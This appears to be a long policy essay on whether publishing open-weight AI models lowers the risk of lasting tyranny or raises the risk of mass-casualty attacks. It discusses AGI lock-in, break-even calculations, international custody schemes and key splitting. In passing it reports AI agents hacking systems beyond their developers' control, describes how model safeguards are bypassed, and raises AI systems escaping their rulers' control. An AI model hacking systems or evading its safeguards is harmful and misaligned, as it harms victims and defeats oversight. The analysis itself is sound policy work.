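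### Could AI make a tyranny last?

The Kim family has held North Korea since 1948. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Communists ruled Russia for 74. In a post for Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether such regimes ended quickly because of an inherent weakness or a lucky accident that later rulers could learn to avoid.

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Caplan says he thinks the main weakness of totalitarian regimes was succession. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. The regimes softened under new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping dropped much of Maoism, and Gorbachev lost control of his modest reforms.

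These successors had lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide the outside world from its officials, as North Korea does, but then it can't borrow foreign ideas. Caplan expects such a regime to fall so far behind that its neighbours can eventually remove it at little risk. A world state would have no neighbours, so it could stagnate safely, and its future leaders would never see a better way of life. Caplan therefore considers world government the most dangerous political development for human freedom.

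He fears technologies that would solve the succession problem, such as brain scans that expose doubters, genetic selection for obedience, and drugs that keep a dictator alive. He is less worried about surveillance, which catches dissidents but not the secret sceptics inside the ruling party.

AI might solve it more directly. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence would let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They use the term for AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.

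The first part is about memory. A founder's written instructions never cover every later case, but an AI system that had learned the founder's views in detail could answer new questions as the founder would have. Keeping several copies of such a system and using the version most of them agree on can also preserve it almost perfectly. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, independently of the others, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With nine copies, the majority is wrong about one time in 80 million.

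Human officials' own ambitions can weaken their loyalty, while AI officials might have only the goals their makers gave them. Experience could still change those goals. To prevent this, the institution could use a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision, put the same question to many copies and take the majority answer, or ban any line of thought that seemed likely to change the goals.

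An institution that already dominated the world's economy and armies could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival. It could also keep copies of itself all over the planet, so that no local disaster would destroy it.

Finnveden and colleagues focus on what is feasible and barely discuss how likely anyone is to do it. They note that the same methods could be used to preserve democracy or basic rights. They are least sure about the AI's loyalty, because nobody yet knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. A dictator who relied on such a system too early might lose power to it, which would be a different catastrophe.

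Their argument about enemies assumes an institution that already dominates the world. A regime with strong rivals would still have to keep up with them, and Caplan doubted that any country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to subdue the others. Rivals don't guarantee that a regime will fall, though. North Korea fell far behind its neighbours decades ago, but its nuclear weapons would make removing its government extremely risky.

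The evidence on succession is mixed too. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, since most lose power in other ways. But Caplan is concerned with the few, such as Stalin, who had crushed all opposition, and for them death was the main limit.

The idea of lock-in has thin support for something so consequential. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, a writer who thinks AI could fix the shape of society for billions of years calls his own treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more thorough, but its argument is about machines that nobody has built. No past ruler had such machines, so history can't confirm or refute the argument.

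### How likely is a lasting tyranny?

Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries never falls, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admits that these numbers are guesses, and gives them so that others can see exactly where they disagree with him.

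80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody then tries to achieve it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

Spread evenly over ten centuries, Caplan's 5 per cent comes to about 0.5 per cent a century, which is close to the 80,000 Hours estimate. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because Caplan wrote before modern AI and 80,000 Hours knew his estimate. The 80,000 Hours figure is also very sensitive to the three guesses behind it. Doubling each of them would make it eight times as large, or 2.5 per cent.

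Both estimates are for regimes that last a very long time. A world tyranny lasting 50 years should be more likely than one lasting a thousand, and a national tyranny more likely still, since several already exist. Caplan also distinguishes totalitarian regimes, which try to control all of life, from ordinary authoritarian ones, which have always been durable.

Estimates of the probability of an attack are no firmer. Greenblatt's estimate for open models, roughly equivalent to one extra pandemic of 30 million deaths every 300 years, is also a judgement.

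### The break-even rule

Suppose that publishing a model lowers the probability of tyranny by t and raises the probability of an attack by a, both over the same period. Call the losses from the two disasters L(tyranny) and L(attack). Publishing saves t × L(tyranny) in expectation and costs a × L(attack). If nothing else is at stake, it is better to publish only if

t × L(tyranny) > a × L(attack).

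The 50-year world tyranny means a loss of 41 billion life-years, and the pandemic that kills 30 million people means a loss of 0.9 billion. Publishing therefore reduces the expected loss if it lowers the risk of tyranny by more than about 1/46 of the amount by which it raises the risk of the pandemic. For an attack at Bostrom's threshold, it has to lower the risk of tyranny by more than about nine-tenths of the amount by which it raises the risk of the attack.

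These results depend heavily on how long the tyranny lasts. The table below shows how large an increase in attack risk would cancel out a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a world tyranny.

| Length of the tyranny | Loss in life-years | Offsetting rise in risk of a 30-million pandemic | Offsetting rise in risk of an attack at Bostrom's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.2 billion | 0.9 points | 0.02 points |
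| 50 years | 41 billion | 4.6 points | 0.11 points |
| 1,000 years | 820 billion | 91 points | 2.2 points |

If each death loses 30 years of life, Greenblatt's estimate of 100,000 extra deaths a year would mean 0.3 billion life-years lost over a century. To offset that loss by preventing a 50-year world tyranny, open models would have to lower the probability of one by about 0.7 percentage points over the century. That reduction is more than twice the 0.3 per cent risk that 80,000 Hours assigns to permanent tyranny, though a shorter tyranny should be more likely.

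Now suppose that the tyranny is the lasting kind and that open models cut its 0.3 per cent probability by a tenth. The benefit of the lower risk would equal the harm of the deaths if the tyranny lasted about 1,200 years. If it lasted a million years, lowering its probability by only one in three million would be worth the deaths.

The chance of recovery affects the expected loss from a tyranny by changing how long it lasts. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year lasts 50 years on average, and one with a 0.1 per cent chance lasts a thousand. When the duration is uncertain, the longest possibility tends to account for most of the expected loss. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a world tyranny ends after 50 years and a 1 per cent chance that AI preserves it for a million years. Its expected duration is about 10,000 years, and nearly all of the expected loss comes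 from the 1 per cent chance.

Someone who finds lock-in plausible will therefore accept much more added risk of attack to prevent it than someone who expects every regime to decay within a century. The two could agree on every fact about open models and still disagree about whether to publish them. It would be unwise to let a one-in-a-hundred guess about the next million years decide the matter alone, but ignoring lock-in means giving it a probability of zero, which nobody has justified either.

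### The value of life without freedom

The assumption that tyranny removes a tenth of life's value matters as much as how long the tyranny lasts. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao still had families, friendships and work they cared about, which suggests that their lives remained worth living. But Caplan suspects that "an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction", and he quotes George Orwell's description in *1984* of a world with no emotions except fear, rage, triumph and self-abasement. If life under tyranny were worse than not being alive, each person would lose more than one life-year per year. If each person lost 1.2 life-years per year, the loss from the 50-year world tyranny would be 492 billion life-years, twice the figure for the extinction of everyone now living.

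Bostrom suggests that a rich and secure dictator might be much milder than Orwell's. But in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar points out that a ruler with nothing to fear would have no reason to keep promises. Even a kind dictator might also make the moral mistakes of the day permanent. She asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to do this with their moral blind spots.

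Some philosophers would object to any exchange rate between deaths and lost freedom, because freedom isn't a quantity of welfare and losing it wrongs people even when they are comfortable. Yet people sometimes make this trade for themselves, as East Germans did when they risked death at the Berlin Wall. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepts a 10 per cent risk of dying to escape a regime gives up four expected years of life, so they must think life under the regime is at least a tenth worse than life in freedom.

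This way of estimating the loss probably gives too high a figure for the population as a whole, because the people who fled were those who minded it most, and many also hoped to be richer in the West. Most East Germans stayed, but that doesn't show they minded little, since leaving could mean losing their families as well as risking their lives.

Someone who rejects the exchange rate can still compare the two by deaths alone. By that measure, a world regime as murderous as the Khmer Rouge would be worse than an attack at Bostrom's threshold, but a tyranny that does not kill on a large scale would count for nothing, which seems plainly wrong. An exchange rate is crude, but anyone who has to choose between policies will end up using one, at least implicitly.

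### Future generations

The table puts the loss from extinction at 246 billion life-years because it counts only people alive today. A thousand-year tyranny would mostly harm people not yet born, so a fair comparison has to treat them the same way in both cases.

If possible future people count fully, extinction is far worse than a lasting tyranny. Over any given period, a tyranny that removes a tenth of life's value is a tenth as bad as extinction, so offsetting a rise in the risk of extinction would take a cut ten times as large in the risk of permanent tyranny. On the view that nobody is harmed by never being born, a lasting tyranny can easily be worse than extinction, because it harms every generation that lives under it, while extinction harms only the people it kills.

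On either view, future people add little to the harm of the pandemic that kills 30 million, because humanity would survive it and the population would probably recover within a few years. Future people matter to the comparison mostly when one of the disasters is permanent.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) uses the size of the future to argue for an intrusive state. He had previously seen no very strong argument against libertarianism. His title is partly a joke, and he defends only close monitoring of everybody, not prison camps or censorship.

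He calculates that if humanity lasts another million years, with 8 billion people living 80 years each, there will be 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is therefore an expected loss of 100 million lives, though most people would dismiss so small a risk.

He then argues that the risk is bound to grow. Advancing technology lets people achieve larger effects at lower cost, and nearly anything that can do great good can also do great harm. If this continues, one person will eventually be able to destroy everything cheaply. Among 8 billion people, somebody will want to, so once any individual can destroy the species, he writes, "the next day, the species will be destroyed".

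Huemer considers two milder answers than constant monitoring. Governments could restrict only the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but there may soon be too many to identify in time. Or people could build defences, but he thinks attack is usually cheaper. In the Cold War, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets that the United States would respond to a missile shield by building more missiles, and they gave up the idea. That leaves constant monitoring, which Huemer would apply to officials above all. He ends by asking readers for a better alternative.

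One respondent told Huemer that the state has always been the best tool for destroying whole peoples. Huemer agreed, but answered that this doesn't stop a lone madman. Another proposed changing human nature through culture or genetics. Huemer replied that evolution shaped people to survive and some still kill themselves, so such changes might make destructive people rare but not rare enough. A third proposed making sellers of dangerous technology liable for its misuse, so that they would investigate their customers. This is a good idea for DNA suppliers, but it wouldn't help with something that anybody can copy.

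A commenter on Leong's forum post *Mike Huemer on The Case for Tyranny* (2020) objected that universal monitoring creates a single point of failure and gives those in charge no reason to behave well. Huemer wants officials to be monitored most closely, but this doesn't answer the objection because he never says who would monitor them. According to another comment, he still called the vulnerable world hypothesis the strongest argument for a strong state in a 2021 interview. By then he was interested in "distributed monitoring", in which no single body does all the watching, but he was not ready to recommend it.

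Huemer's argument also omits a harm that would be enormous by his own method. If monitoring led to a permanent world tyranny that removed a tenth of life's value, the loss over a million years would equal 10 trillion lives. Caplan's estimates allow a rough test, since going from many countries to one raises his probability of a lasting totalitarian world state by about 25 percentage points. If that state lasted as long as humanity, the change would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 2.5 points, assuming life lost a tenth of its value, or by more than 12.5 points if it lost half. Huemer is surely right that a world in which anyone could destroy everything would meet either condition. But nobody has shown that extinction through today's open models is even possible, so his argument does not yet support monitoring everyone who uses them.

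### Imposing a risk of death to protect liberty

Even if the expected benefits of publishing a model outweigh the expected harms, anyone who dies in a resulting epidemic never agreed to the risk. Most moral traditions hold that exposing strangers to a risk of death needs a better justification than a favourable total.

Free societies do accept some deaths for the sake of liberty. Courts release suspects they can't convict, and a few of those suspects kill again. Countries have sent conscripts to die in wars against invaders who would have let most of the population live. Those governments answer, at least in principle, to the people who bear the risk, but a Chinese or American company that publishes a model exposes people in Nigeria and Peru to risk without giving them a vote.

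If keeping models closed makes tyranny more likely, it also exposes people to a risk they never accepted, and tyranny has often included mass murder. Even if arming a killer is worse than failing to protect somebody from a dictator, a government that builds a system of control which a dictator later takes over has armed the dictator. Bostrom says that even if preventive policing increased the risk of totalitarianism overall, it might be justified if it stopped mass destruction by individuals. A defender of open models makes the same kind of argument for accepting a greater risk of mass destruction to prevent tyranny, and neither side can get the consent of everyone it would put at risk.

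Rights still limit what this comparison can justify. They count heavily against a policy that would almost certainly kill many identifiable people for a speculative gain in freedom, or imprison many innocent people for a speculative gain in safety. Bostrom expects that after a few major cities were destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If he is right, people's respect for rights would depend on how recently they had seen a disaster, which is a reason to set limits on emergency powers before a disaster happens.

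## Whether open weights trade one danger for the other

The break-even rule weighs a fall in the risk of tyranny against a rise in the risk of attack. It works only if publishing a model makes tyranny less likely and attacks more likely than keeping it closed would. The two disasters also have to be fairly independent. If attacks tend to cause tyrannies, or tyrannies tend to cause mass killing, comparing only the direct effects gives the wrong answer.

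All of these conditions can fail, and for some models publication makes both dangers worse or both better.

### An attack can bring on a tyranny

On 27 February 1933 an arsonist burned the German parliament building. The fire killed nobody, but the next day Hitler's cabinet obtained a decree suspending freedom of speech, the press and assembly. The police used it to arrest thousands of Communists, and it stayed in force until 1945.

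A real massacre could make such powers much easier to obtain, and Bostrom expects the public to support mass detention if cities are destroyed. Attacks don't always have this effect. Japan stayed a democracy after Aum Shinrikyo's nerve-gas attack, and in 1997 an official commission refused to outlaw the cult under the country's anti-subversion law.

Even a modest chance that an attack leads to tyranny matters if attacks become more common. Suppose that publishing a model directly lowers the risk of tyranny by 0.1 percentage points but raises the risk of a major attack by one point. If one such attack in ten led to tyranny, the extra attacks would raise the risk of tyranny by 0.1 points, canceling the reduction.

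After an attack, people could also lose the open models that were supposed to protect them from tyranny. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* warns that a single serious misuse could "end openness altogether". So even people who worry only about tyranny have reason to want attacks to be rare.

### Closed models can also help attackers

Konwinski calls the instinct to centralise access to AI one of the least examined assumptions in the debate. Closing a model prevents attacks only to the extent that attackers can't get its abilities another way, and they have several. A spy or an employee can steal the weights. Criminals can buy access from illegal resellers, as Britain's NCSC found. They can also write prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues say people can consistently bypass safeguards even on models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities.

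A rival can also copy a closed model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its output. According to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee of the US Congress, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to harvest the output of leading American models. Several of those developers publish their weights, so some of a closed model's abilities still reach the public a few months later.

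A closed model can also cause harm while its developer fully controls it. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian Medicare database, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026).

All this reduces the safety benefit of keeping a model closed but doesn't eliminate it. If publishing a model would add one percentage point to the risk of attack, but the model has a 30 per cent chance of leaking anyway, keeping it closed still avoids 0.7 points of risk on average. Even if it leaks, a delay of a few months has some value.

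Theft of a model's weights can be worse for freedom than their publication. An intelligence service that steals the weights has no reason to share them, so a government could have the model while its citizens did not. Anyone who wants models kept closed should therefore care a great deal about how well developers guard the weights.

### Governments can kill on a larger scale

If concentrated power makes war or state massacres more likely, keeping models closed may cause deaths as well as a loss of liberty. Bostrom's argument leads towards stronger government, but he observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on modern governments' ability to collect taxes, conscript soldiers and spread propaganda. He thinks better domestic surveillance could easily make such wars more likely, unless countries also had a reliable way to settle their disputes.

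A seizure of power is dangerous in itself when the country has nuclear weapons. Bostrom notes that during the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch.

Concentration could also save lives. A strong enough world government might prevent all wars, which Bostrom lists as a possible benefit, and a country with a secure lead in AI might deter its rivals. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

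Some algebra shows how much these connections matter. As before, let t be the direct fall in the risk of tyranny from publishing a model, and a the direct rise in the risk of an attack. Let c be the chance that an attack leads to tyranny, and d the chance that a tyranny causes killing on the same scale as the attack. Publishing lowers the overall risk of tyranny only if t is greater than c × a. It raises the overall risk of mass killing only if a is greater than d × t. A real trade-off needs both, which means

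c < t/a < 1/d.

Publishing increases both dangers if t/a is below c, and reduces both if t/a is above 1/d. With illustrative values of 0.1 for c and 0.25 for d, there is a trade-off whenever t is between 0.1a and 4a. That range is wide, so these connections change the size of the trade-off more often than they eliminate it.

### A download can help the ruler more than the opposition

The algebra assumes that t is positive, meaning that releasing a model makes tyranny less likely. But rulers can download models too, and a release that helps a secret police force more than its opponents makes tyranny more likely.

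This is a particular problem with the most capable models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that running and retraining the largest open models takes resources and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors. That gives less reason to worry about lone terrorists, but a security ministry also has far more resources than nearly any dissident. The models most useful against a government's AI are therefore the ones its opponents would find hardest to run.

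The effect also varies by country, so any single value of t is an average. A commenter on Greenblatt's *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* suggests that North Korea probably can't train a leading model from scratch but might be able to retrain one on a large scale, including for weapons. For North Korea, a release could therefore increase both dangers. In a democracy whose government already buys the best closed models, the same release would give the government almost nothing new but would be useful to newspapers and opposition parties.

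### Which models pose a real dilemma

The ten most downloaded open models vary so much in ability and risk that *Beyond the Binary* argues against judging them as one class. The table sorts models by the likely added effect of publishing them, given what people can already download. Its examples are based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Risk of attack | Risk of tyranny | Example |
|---|---|---|
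| Unchanged or slightly lower | Lower | gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open model of 2025 |
| Higher | Lower | Z.ai's most advanced open model of September 2026 |
| Lower | Higher | A model that recognises faces in camera footage |
| Higher | Higher | A model that steers armed drones |

The small OpenAI model runs on a good laptop, so an activist or a clinic can use it privately. An attacker has no reason to choose it, because much stronger open models exist. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and hardly anyone in this dispute wants to ban them.

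Face recognition might help the police find a plotter, but it is at least as useful to them for finding everyone who attended a protest. Software that steers armed drones would let a small group attack a crowd and let a ruler replace soldiers who might refuse to shoot. An opposition movement could use it too, but governments can afford many more drones.

The hard case is a highly capable general model. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the new model from Z.ai, also called Zhipu, could build complete hacking tools by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committee says anyone can remove the Z.ai model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. But the same abilities could help a newspaper protect its sources or examine a government's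 software.

Few models are in this position at any one time. DeepSeek adopted a policy on 3 December that treats them separately (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model weaker than the best open one can be released after an ordinary safety assessment. One that matches or beats the best open model needs further analysis and the approval of an ethics committee. For one that reaches the level of the best closed models, DeepSeek also has to show a comfortable margin of safety.

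This is a sensible way to find the hard cases for attacks, although the threshold rises whenever any developer, even a careless one, publishes a stronger model. It is less helpful for assessing the risk of tyranny, because none of the four areas covers government surveillance.

Sharing a model's weights stops being a hard trade-off between the two dangers as the model ages. GLM-5.2 was among the strongest open models in June, but by November attackers could get better ones, so another copy of it added little danger.

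Release may also stop being worth considering once models become capable enough. Greenblatt thinks the benefits of releasing models that help amateurs with biological weapons, including a lower risk of an AI-assisted coup, probably outweigh the resulting deaths. He expects release to become harmful once models can speed up progress in AI algorithms by perhaps half, survive and spread by themselves, or greatly speed up research into new biological weapons. On his view, the dilemma is real only for models that can help amateurs with biological weapons but have not reached any of these later thresholds, and developers may pass through that range quickly as models improve.

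### Alexander's argument for waiting

Even people who expect open release to end badly may not want to fight it now. In an August 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander predicts that openness won't last but argues against campaigning for a ban.

His main reason is that governments react to disasters far more readily than they prepare for them, and he cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID-19 and the break-in at Hugging Face. Campaigning in advance is slow and thankless, so he would do it only for dangers where acting after the first small disaster would be too late.

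He doesn't think hacking is such a danger. Criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, victims will sue, and the government will panic and ban the models long before the internet collapses. Or defenders will have good enough AI of their own, and no ban will be necessary.

He finds bioterrorism scarier but applies the same reasoning. Most bioterrorists are bad at it, and the median death toll in Wikipedia's list of attacks by non-state groups is zero. Anthrax, ricin and botulinum toxin don't spread from person to person the way a pandemic virus does. Before AI makes such attacks a thousand times as effective, it will make them twice as effective, so an anthrax mailing will kill two people instead of one. He expects the government to ban everything at that point.

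Supporters of open models, he says, are numerous and convinced they are right. Fighting them early would use up all the political support that people worried about AI have, and would still fail. He would rather state his prediction honestly, save that support for dangers that can't wait, such as a takeover by superintelligent AI, and give the open-model camp a chance to prove him wrong. He would still back good policies that happened to hurt open models.

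The median is a poor guide to the danger because nearly all the expected deaths come from the rare attack that starts a pandemic. Alexander also recognises that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempted attacks between a twofold increase and a thousandfold one. But he thinks it more likely that AI will make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will get people's attention.

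The chance of a warning depends on how long that interval lasts and how often attempts occur. Going from twofold to a thousandfold takes about nine doublings, so the interval would last about three years if effectiveness doubled every four months. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in three years, and so of no warning, is e^(−3r). That is 5 per cent for an average of one attempt a year and 55 per cent for one every five years.

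A ban would also leave the published models in circulation. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people download gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. This matters less if governments act at once, because the surviving copies would be only as dangerous as the model behind the first small attack. But if effectiveness doubled every four months and a ban took a year, developers could publish models eight times as dangerous before it took effect. Bostrom says that even a lead time of a few days may be too long, and that people may still be denying the danger when the time to act has passed.

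### What happened after a first shock

South Korea's financial sector is a small test of whether governments act after a warning. After a large data breach at the credit-card company Lotte Card in 2025, regulators repeatedly told financial firms to inspect their systems and tighten their controls. A year later, inspectors found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms, including missing updates and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

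By then attackers had broken into 16 firms. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, they used an open-source hacking tool made in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. They took about 100,000 personal records but apparently no account or card numbers, which was close to the kind of small disaster Alexander predicted.

South Korea responded quickly. The police assigned 28 investigators, and the president promised money and staff. *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 3 per cent in 11 days, and that banks hired specialists and bought AI defences. Regulators planned to make chief executives and boards more accountable. These measures all concerned the banks and the criminals, not the release of models. South Korea could have done little about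 releases anyway, because DeepSeek is Chinese. Alexander's argument works only if the government that suffers the shock can stop the next release or persuade the government that can.

The United States did not rush into a ban either. On 21 September, after the summer's hacks by American closed models, President Trump wrote that he was "not going to stifle Growth" in AI (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). His administration's unpublished system for reviewing new models was far less restrictive than a ban. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

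That supports Alexander's view that a campaign for an early ban would fail. It also counts against his expectation that a small disaster will be enough to make a ban possible. But none of these hacks killed anyone, and two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter might frighten people far more than 100,000 stolen records. If a ban requires a much bigger disaster, that disaster could also lead to the emergency powers that defenders of open models fear.

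## Shared international custody of the most capable models

Banning the release of a dangerous model keeps it from the public but leaves it with the company that built it, and with any government that can give that company orders. Advocates of multilateral custody propose instead that several states or institutions hold the model's weights jointly, so that none of them could use the weights alone. Nobody has tried this with an AI model. The closest precedent is a 1946 American plan for international ownership of the materials and factories used to make atomic bombs.

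### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how nations could jointly control atomic energy. The committee passed the work to five consultants, led by the public administrator David Lilienthal and advised on the science by Robert Oppenheimer. Their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, explains why they gave up on inspection as the main safeguard. Most of the steps toward nuclear power are also steps toward a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge a country's intentions. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and few good scientists would want the dreary work. Countries that suspected one another of cheating would also be tempted to cheat first.

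The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease all the world's useful uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could run safer reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority. Any mine or plant outside the Authority would be a warning sign in itself because, as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that none would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil.

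Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, his main change was to add certain punishment for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium to come first, while the United States kept its bombs until later. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay.

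On 31 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet programme. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little reason to give it up. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have abandoned that programme, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Zaidi and Dafoe think a bargain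 might have been easier if the two powers had been equally strong.

The same difficulty arises with AI, since the leader has to give up its lead and the follower has to let foreigners inspect its work. In some ways AI is harder to control. Making a bomb requires uranium, but anybody with a disk can copy a model. Private companies, not governments, build the leading models. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful.

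The 1946 plan also relied on the consultants' mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" fuel so that countries could burn it in reactors but not use it in bombs. An AI consortium would make a similar mistake if it gave members a copy of a model with the dangerous knowledge removed and they could train that knowledge back in.

### Who would hold the weights, and who would vote

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent of the Authority. One institution would have the sole legal right to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above a fixed amount of computing. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Inspectors would not have to judge what a larger run was for, just as they would not have had to judge the purpose of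 a uranium mine under the 1946 plan. The consortium would work at a site isolated from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. The paper leaves open how to get governments to agree to this.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a more commercial precedent. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites, only two years after Congress passed the law that started the project. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent from other members. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without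 agreement, so that the Europeans could delay them but not block them forever.

Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969. The Americans had secured a quick agreement on favourable terms by promising to renegotiate it, and the new treaty of 1973 capped their vote at 40 per cent. National and regional satellite systems and undersea cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

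Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. It is weaker evidence that custody of dangerous models would work. A rival satellite network took some customers from Intelsat, but a rival that published an equivalent AI model would defeat the purpose of custody.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the precedent, and describes the draft as work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its details. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more existing companies to do the work.

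| | Multinational AGI Consortium (2023) | "Intelsat for AGI" (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The consortium, at one secure site | The nine founders, each with part of an encrypted copy |
| Who may use the models | At first only its researchers; members share the benefits | Members, and other countries in good standing through a restricted online service |
| How votes work | Not specified | In proportion to investment, with 52 per cent for the United States; major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and of the founders |
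| What happens to outsiders | No large training runs; countries that do not sign cannot import advanced chips | Countries that stop training leading models get access and a share of the profits; the rest lose all AI-related trade |

The voting rules in the 2026 scheme restrain the United States less than they seem to. Releasing a model's weights is a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes. But companies can buy up to 23 per cent of the shares, and their shares carry no votes. If they bought all 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. The main restraint would then be the second condition, under which the United States would still need the support of five of the other eight founders.

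Any six founders could unlock the weights, with or without the Americans, even though no vote could pass against American wishes. A treaty would have to reconcile the two rules, or six allies could open a model they had no legal right to use.

Sharing a model is easier if members accept weaker control. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a US-led partnership that would train a leading model on jointly bought chips. Members would either use the model over the internet or receive a copy, which a licensed company or public body would run in their own country. Local copies answer faster, and nobody abroad can switch them off. But anyone holding a complete copy can misuse it without the other members' consent, so distributing copies is closer to separate ownership by a small group than to shared custody.

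In 2026 governments and companies were discussing bodies that would oversee developers without holding their models' weights. In May OpenAI backed a global AI body that would be led by the United States and include China (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September twenty countries and the European Union, without the United States or China, asked the United Nations for a watchdog that could verify compliance (Linford, *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier*, 2026).

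### Splitting the key

Custodians can share control of a model by encrypting its weights and dividing the key, which is a long number. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key among n holders so that any k of them can rebuild it, but fewer than k learn nothing about it. Suppose the key is 7, there are five custodians, and any three should be able to rebuild it.

1. A computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and uses them to define the curve y = 7 + 3x + 2x². The key is the height of the curve at x = 0.
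2. Each custodian gets the height at one other point. At x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the heights are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72.
3. Suppose the first three custodians pool their numbers. The curve rises by 9 from 12 to 21 and by 13 from 21 to 34, so each rise is 4 more than the last. The rise before these must have been 5, which puts the height at x = 0 at 12 − 5 = 7.

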